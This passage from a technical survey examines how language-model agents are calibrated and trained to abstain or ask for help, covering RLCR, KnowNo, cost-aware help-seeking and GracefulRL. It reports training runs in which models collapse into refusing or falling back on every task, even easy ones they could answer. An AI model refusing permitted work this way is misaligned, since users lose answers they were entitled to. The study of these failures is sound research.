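Tools can also change how confident a model is in its answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for math problems. They compared three setups: no tool, a tool the model knew about only from its prompt, and a tool it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups, so lower is better.

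| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to search results being noisy while code gives definite feedback. A web page about the right person can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer, but a program that crashes is hard to mistake for success.

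That is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject matter along with the tool, so part of the difference may come from comparing trivia with math. The improvement with code is also modest in absolute terms, since a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers to competition problems is still badly overconfident.

The team then trained search agents to state a confidence q along with each answer. A simple reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. Under this reward, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The team's alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart:

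- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

Under the new reward, every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer earns at most 0. The difference between the two rewards matters most on hard questions. If the agent has a chance p of being right and states p honestly, it earns p² on average under the simple reward and p + βp² under the new one when both weights equal β. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the average simple reward but more than 0.1 to the average new one.

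The weights β₁ and β₂ must be equal for an agent to score highest on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an 80% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

Training of this kind cut the ECE by up to 68% compared with the baselines, at about the same accuracy. It also raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by up to 17%. Temperature scaling can't improve the AUROC of a stated confidence, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. The improvement carried over to a new set of factual questions and, the team reports, to live web search. Both are still searches for facts, so they are fairly mild tests of how the agents handle unfamiliar tasks.

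### KnowNo, which asks when more than one option remains

Even a better-calibrated agent needs a rule for when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that sets this rule for robots using conformal prediction. This statistical technique turns scores into a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. In KnowNo, a language model proposes several actions and scores each one. The robot discards the implausible actions, acts if exactly one is left, and otherwise asks a person.

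To find the cutoff, the designer needs a calibration set of tasks for which someone has marked the right action. Suppose there are 99 of them and the robot should keep the right action at least 90% of the time:

1. For each calibration task, record the score that the model gave to the right action.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 10th lowest as the cutoff.
3. On a new task, keep every action that scores at least as high as the cutoff.

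If the new task is like the old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. It falls below the cutoff only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a 10% chance. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and the user asks the robot to bring "the cup". If the scores are 0.50 for a mug, 0.35 for a glass and 0.15 for a bowl, two options are left, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the scores are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the mug is left, so the robot fetches it. If people always answer correctly, the robot does the right thing on at least 90% of tasks, because it can go wrong only when it has discarded the right action.

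A stricter target makes the robot ask more questions. For a 95% target, the cutoff is the fifth-lowest score. If that score is 0.05, the robot keeps all three options in the second case too, so it asks.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, and with uninformative scores it would have to ask nearly every time. The 90% is an average, so the robot could do much worse on some rare kind of task. If a plan has ten steps with a separate 90% guarantee for each, the chance of keeping the right action throughout could be as low as 35% when the errors are independent, or lower when they aren't. The designer can avoid this by calibrating on whole plans, using the lowest score given to any right action in each plan.

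The most serious limit is that the new task has to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that every order of the 100 tasks is equally likely. Independent tasks from one distribution satisfy this, but tasks from a new kind of home may not. If the right action scores below 0.2 on 40% of the tasks there, the robot discards it 40% of the time. Sometimes this leaves a single wrong action, which the robot carries out without asking. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold for image classifiers fails in the same way.

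### When help is worth its cost

KnowNo asks whenever several actions are plausible, regardless of how slow or useful the help is. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, include the cost. In one of their tasks, an agent can answer a factual question at once or search first, and searching multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount γ. The agent should search if

γ × (chance of being right after searching) ≥ (chance of being right without it)

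If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 without searching and γ = 0.8 after searching, and the agent has a 75% chance of being correct after it searches, then searching has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The agent should therefore search unless it has more than a 60% chance of answering correctly without searching. A model with 90% stated confidence but only 30% accuracy would answer immediately and earn 0.3 on average instead of 0.6.

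Ding and colleagues found errors of about that size. On PopQA, a collection of questions about obscure facts, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.618. They used held-out questions to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into an actual success rate, which lowered the ECE to 0.029. The agent then gets the corrected estimate in its prompt and decides for itself what to do.

Another task involves data files in an unknown format, and a small separate network estimates the likely format from the file's name. In a toy problem, even the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy when given the right probabilities. Reinforcement learning also worked better when the prompt included the estimates. The researchers suspect that a model trained for a long time on factual questions would learn more facts before it learned to correct its confidence.

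These estimates come from old examples, so, like KnowNo's cutoff, they can be wrong in new situations. The agent also cannot abstain, and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as no answer.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of help as the chance that it would make the agent's output materially better, for example by correcting a wrong answer. If an agent has a 40% chance of being right about one question and a helper could correct a tenth of its errors, the value of help is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right about another question and the helper could correct nine tenths of its errors, the value is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The agent has more reason to ask for help with the second question, although it is more confident there.

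They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting missed requests, the share of cases in which help would have improved the output but the agent didn't ask. The best policy is to ask whenever the value of help is above some threshold. The difficulty is that an agent that doesn't ask never finds out whether it should have. Their online algorithm therefore asks at random now and then:

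1. Estimate the value of help, and ask if the estimate is above the current threshold.
2. If it is below, ask anyway with a small probability μ.
3. If help turns out to be useful in a case below the threshold, lower the threshold a lot. If it is useful in a case above the threshold, raise the threshold slightly.

With μ = 0.1, a target of 20% missed requests and a step size of 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.07 in the first case and rises by 0.002 in the second. The larger fall makes up for the nine in ten cases below the threshold that the algorithm doesn't check. The falls and rises balance when the agent misses 20% of the useful requests.

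This limit on missed requests needs no assumption about the distribution of tasks, because the proof relies only on the randomness in the algorithm's own choice of when to ask. The limit holds even if the tasks change over time or the estimates of value are useless, though useless estimates make the agent ask more often than necessary. This generality makes the margin of error wide. At the settings above, the bound on missed requests is about 41% after 10,000 cases in which help was useful and about 22% after a million, with 95% probability.

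In experiments, the missed-request rate settled near the target much sooner than that. Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on four tasks (medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and math). They first let each model decide when to ask for help, then set their algorithm to miss the same share of useful requests. With a simple score that learned from the text of the task, the algorithm asked less often than the model did in all 12 combinations of model and task. With the model's own confidence as the score, the results were erratic, and the algorithm sometimes asked much more often than the model did. Feedback on when help had been useful was a better guide than the models' own judgment.

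The algorithm still needs someone or something to ask, and a way to tell whether the help was useful. In most of the experiments, the researchers could check this by comparing the answers with known solutions. The algorithm's guarantee also covers a long run of cases and counts every missed request for help equally. After a sudden change, the agent may miss many requests before the threshold adjusts, and one of them could come just before an action it can't undo.

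## Training a model to fall back when it is likely to fail

Developers use most of the methods in the last section to decide when a finished model should ask for help. They can also address this during training. They can train the model to state its confidence honestly and then set a threshold below which it falls back, or they can directly reward it for falling back, so that it learns when to do so.

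### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of the first approach RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A language model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence q. Its reward is the simple one to which Xuan's team proposed an alternative: 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

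p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is therefore q = p, which earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

A reward for calibration doesn't always have this second property. If the reward only penalized squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR such an answer scores 0, which is less than the average score of any honest attempt with some chance of success. If RLCR used the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the deliberately wrong answer could again score higher, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

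This reward gives little incentive on very hard questions, but the alternative from Xuan's team avoids this weakness. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training could stall at zero accuracy and zero confidence, and that giving correctness more weight than the squared error prevents this.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. AUROC here measures how well the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

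| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

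On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other questions, it also had a lower calibration error than the alternatives, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large. If that error is all overconfidence, a model with an average confidence of 80% is right 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms.

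The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. On the other questions, the instruction lowered the ECE of the model trained only for right answers from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 without the instruction.

### Why training can end in constant fallback

A developer can train the action itself with the rewards that Arora and colleagues assign, which are 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error. By Chow's rule, the policy with the highest average reward attempts a task when its chance of success is above c. Developers usually maximize the average reward with a policy-gradient method, which samples several attempts at each task and makes those that earned more than average more likely. But this often produces a model that falls back on every task.

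Arora and colleagues show this with a small network that moves through mazes. It can try to reach a goal within 50 steps, or take a passage that is always clear to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counts as an error. With c = 0.4, training with either of two common policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, led the network to go to the safe square every time within a few updates. With RLOO and c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 up, it always fell back.

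The network initially reached the goal about a fifth of the time, so at c = 0.4 the safe square was the better choice. But every maze had a route to the goal, and the network could have learned to find it more often with practice, except that once it stopped heading for the goal, it had no successes to learn from.

Arora and colleagues also prove that the gradient, which determines the size of each update, shrinks in proportion to the chance of any outcome other than the most likely one. If a policy falls back 99.9% of the time, each update therefore does little to make it try more often. *KARL* (2026) describes the same problem with sampled responses. If all the responses to a question have the same outcome, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them.

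The collapse can also affect tasks that the model is already good at. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The mixture was hard enough that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the median chance that the model would answer fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 new easy questions. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right about 95% of the time.

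Che and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same parameters for all questions, so an update that makes it refuse hard questions can make it refuse easy ones too. A control run supports this explanation, because the model kept answering the easy questions when they removed only the reward signal from the hard ones.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that its effect weakens along with the reward signal. The collapse is also easy to miss on a training chart, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

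GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty the designer chose, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples. Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer gets about −3.9 whether the original penalty was 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would get about +3.9. When answers are this rare, training therefore acts as if the penalty were 1 and favors answering above 50% confidence, even if the designer intended a threshold of 90%.

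A model penalized for wrong answers can learn to abstain selectively without collapsing into abstaining on everything. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with various penalties for wrong answers. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced the error rate from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point refused 97% of the easy puzzles but later refused about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

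### How GracefulRL keeps the model trying

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward on each task with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

Only success matters when c = 0, and only avoiding errors matters when c = 1. The logarithm depends on ratios, so raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. Each success therefore counts more as success becomes rarer, and the incentive to try again doesn't fade.

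The algorithm estimates this from samples:

1. Sample N attempts at a task, and count the successes N_S and the fallbacks N_F.
2. Give each success the weight (1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε), each fallback c/(N_S + N_F + ε), and each error 0.
3. Subtract the average weight. Make attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

The constant ε keeps a single lucky success from dominating an update. Suppose c = 0.8, ε = 0, and ten attempts produce one success, eight fallbacks and one error. The ordinary rewards average 0.74 and the GracefulRL weights average 0.1.

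| Outcome | Number | Ordinary reward minus average | GracefulRL weight minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Fallback | 8 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Error | 1 | −0.74 | −0.10 |

With ordinary rewards, the success and the error add up to −0.48, so training makes the model try less often. GracefulRL raises the sum to +0.09, so the model learns to try more often.

In the maze, GracefulRL achieved more success with fewer errors than either a fallback reward tied to the network's current success rate or a policy-gradient method designed to escape this kind of trap. But at c = 0.8, GracefulRL also collapsed into constant fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update, and only 64 preserved some success. When every sampled attempt fails, GracefulRL has no success to give extra weight to. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and all 64 fail 53%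 of the time. The proof that the push toward success doesn't fade covers only the exact gradient, not estimates from samples.

### What the new objective asks for

GracefulRL's objective has a different optimum from the average reward. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with a fixed chance p, and the model makes an attempt with probability a. The chance of success is then ap, and the chance of an error is a(1 − p). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

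(1 − c)/a = c(1 − p)/(1 − a(1 − p)), so a = (1 − c)/(1 − p)

If p is at least c, the ratio (1 − c)/(1 − p) is 1 or more, so the model should always attempt the task. If p is below c, the model should attempt the task with probability equal to this ratio, whereas Chow's rule would never attempt it. The table uses c = 0.8.

| Chance of success, p | Attempts under GracefulRL's objective | Errors | Average reward | Average reward under Chow's rule |
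|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Below the threshold, the share of tasks that end in error is always 1 − c, however hard the tasks are. The extra attempts are useful practice during training but can do real damage in use. Suppose a designer sets c = 0.99 because an error is 99 times as bad as a success is good, compared with falling back. On 1,000 tasks with a 10% chance of success, a model that is optimal under this objective would make about 11 attempts, with ten errors and one success. Having the model always choose the more probable of attempting and falling back wouldn't restore Chow's rule either, because at c = 0.8 it would lower the threshold for attempting from 80% to 60%.

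A trained model won't follow this formula exactly. Its chance of success changes as it learns, and it may find out partway through an attempt that something has gone wrong. On tasks where no sampled attempt succeeds, training also pushes it towards falling back more often than the exact objective would.

### Competition math and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on math problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from always attempt an answer (c = 0) to be careful and don't guess (c = 0.8). On AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

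The model was right about 21% of the time when it always answered at c = 0, and about 18% of the time at c = 0.8. At c = 0.8, the cautious version answered about 27% of the time, and two thirds of those answers were right. That is much better than one in five, but below the 80% that Chow's rule requires. Its average reward was about 0.76, while a model that always abstained would get 0.80, which is the kind of shortfall the formula predicts. The model is still of some use, since one that always abstains solves nothing, but a designer who really values a fallback at 0.8 would want a stricter rule.

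The model's written reasoning suggests how it kept so much of its success. On a problem about marbles, it calculated that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, recognized that this was impossible and abstained. A model that can detect its own failed attempts does better than one that only estimates in advance how hard a problem is.

Other training methods did worse. With RLOO, a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on every training problem at c = 0.4, while with GracefulRL it reached 21% success and 58% abstention. When the researchers tied the fallback reward to the current success rate, both models eventually stopped abstaining almost entirely.

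GracefulRL also succeeded more often at a given error rate than RLCR with a threshold, but this comparison did not show RLCR at its best. The smaller RLCR model learned to output only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), which left few useful thresholds. The larger one became less accurate after about 400 updates while its Brier score kept improving, and the researchers used that score to choose which version to test.

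Minesweeper tests caution over a series of moves. The model reveals cells on a 6-by-6 board with six hidden mines. Clearing all the safe cells counts as a success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns as a fallback. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on games with eight turns and tested it on 500 new boards with 12 turns each.

| Training | Success | Errors |
|---|---|---|
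| No reward for falling back (c = 0) | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Here the more cautious model also succeeded more often. The model trained without a fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when it was often unlikely to finish in time. At that point a gamble had some chance of earning a reward, while a safe move had almost none. Arora and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward guides the model towards safer positions, from which it can finish more often. Patience could help because every board was solvable without guessing, which isn't true of every task. Each row also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the ten-point gain in success may be due to chance.

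### Is it better to train the action or to select the answers?

A model trained to abstain may improve because it learns when to abstain or because it learns to answer better. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects on factual questions. They compared TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, with a separate selector that withholds the original model's least confident answers. They adjusted the selector so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

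TruthRL made fewer errors, but it was no better at choosing when to abstain. On average, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a selector based on agreement among several sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a selector based on a probe of the model's activations. At the same coverage, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, though the selector did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The more practical advantage is that a designer can control coverage by changing the selector's threshold at any time. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

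Other studies disagree about how much control the reward gives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination. *TIAR* (2026) points out that TruthRL's rewards fix the threshold at 50%, and proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. On math problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by 34 percentage points when they trained a separate model for each penalty, but by only 8 when they trained one model and stated the penalty in the prompt. Arora and colleagues got a much wider range from a single model with five instructions, so instructions don't always have such a weak effect.

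A model that abstains more can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. In Mohamadi and colleagues' math test, a penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The model lost about three right answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

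In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in a model with 14 billion parameters. They tested several changes to its reinforcement learning, but the results varied too much between three runs to show a clear improvement from any of them. A trained selector was more consistent. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, using the selector instead of the model's own recalibrated confidence raised coverage from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23% to 14.5%.

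These results favor using a selector on single questions, although neither study tested GracefulRL. A selector that checks only the final answer would not help in Minesweeper, where a mistake ends the game before there is a final answer. The selector would have to judge every move, or the model would have to learn caution as part of its policy.

### Does trained caution carry over to new situations?

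Arora and colleagues tested their math-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes subjects such as history, medicine and morality. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of abstentions that were appropriate and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size without this training, scored 0.590.

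This is encouraging because the instruction to be careful still had an effect on subjects outside the abstention training. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would have an F1 of about 0.62, which is higher than the untreated model's score and not far below 0.677. (The published scores are averages over 20 data sets, which could change this baseline somewhat.) The rise in F1 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to recognize unanswerable questions rather than to refuse more often.

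The comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct has further problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a separately trained assistant, not the same model before GracefulRL. A language model judged whether it abstained, whereas the researchers counted the trained model's abstentions by searching for the exact words "I don't know". The test is also only partly new, since some of its data sets contain math problems.

The selector in Terven and colleagues' study failed under a much smaller change. They trained and calibrated it on TriviaQA, then used it unchanged on NQ-Open, another collection of short factual questions. At a required confidence of 85%, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong. The error rate was 11% on TriviaQA but 34% on NQ-Open. Averaged over the two thresholds they tested, the selector scored worse on NQ-Open than always abstaining would have. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success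 training on one set of medical exam questions and testing on another, though both sets cover the same subject. Higher penalties again reduced both errors and coverage.

None of these experiments comes close to testing a large agent in an unfamiliar environment. The largest model in them has 14 billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues used GracefulRL only on models of up to 4 billion. They didn't test agents on coding or other long tasks.

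The training methods also depend on an automatic checker that can distinguish success from error. Even short factual answers can be hard to check. Terven and colleagues reviewed a non-random sample of 150 responses and found that their checker had marked 40 acceptable answers as wrong because the wording didn't match. Training with such a checker can teach a model to abstain on questions it answers correctly. A reliable checker may not exist for an agent that edits software or advises a patient.

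Finally, the designer has to define the fallback in advance. In these experiments, the fallback was easy and harmless. The model said "I don't know", stopped clearing the board or walked down an open passage. GracefulRL could in principle train a more difficult fallback, since the maze network earned c only if it reached the safe square, and hitting a wall on the way counted as an error. But the checker must then detect bad fallbacks. A checker that relied on the Cruise car's own record of a side impact might have approved the decision to pull over.
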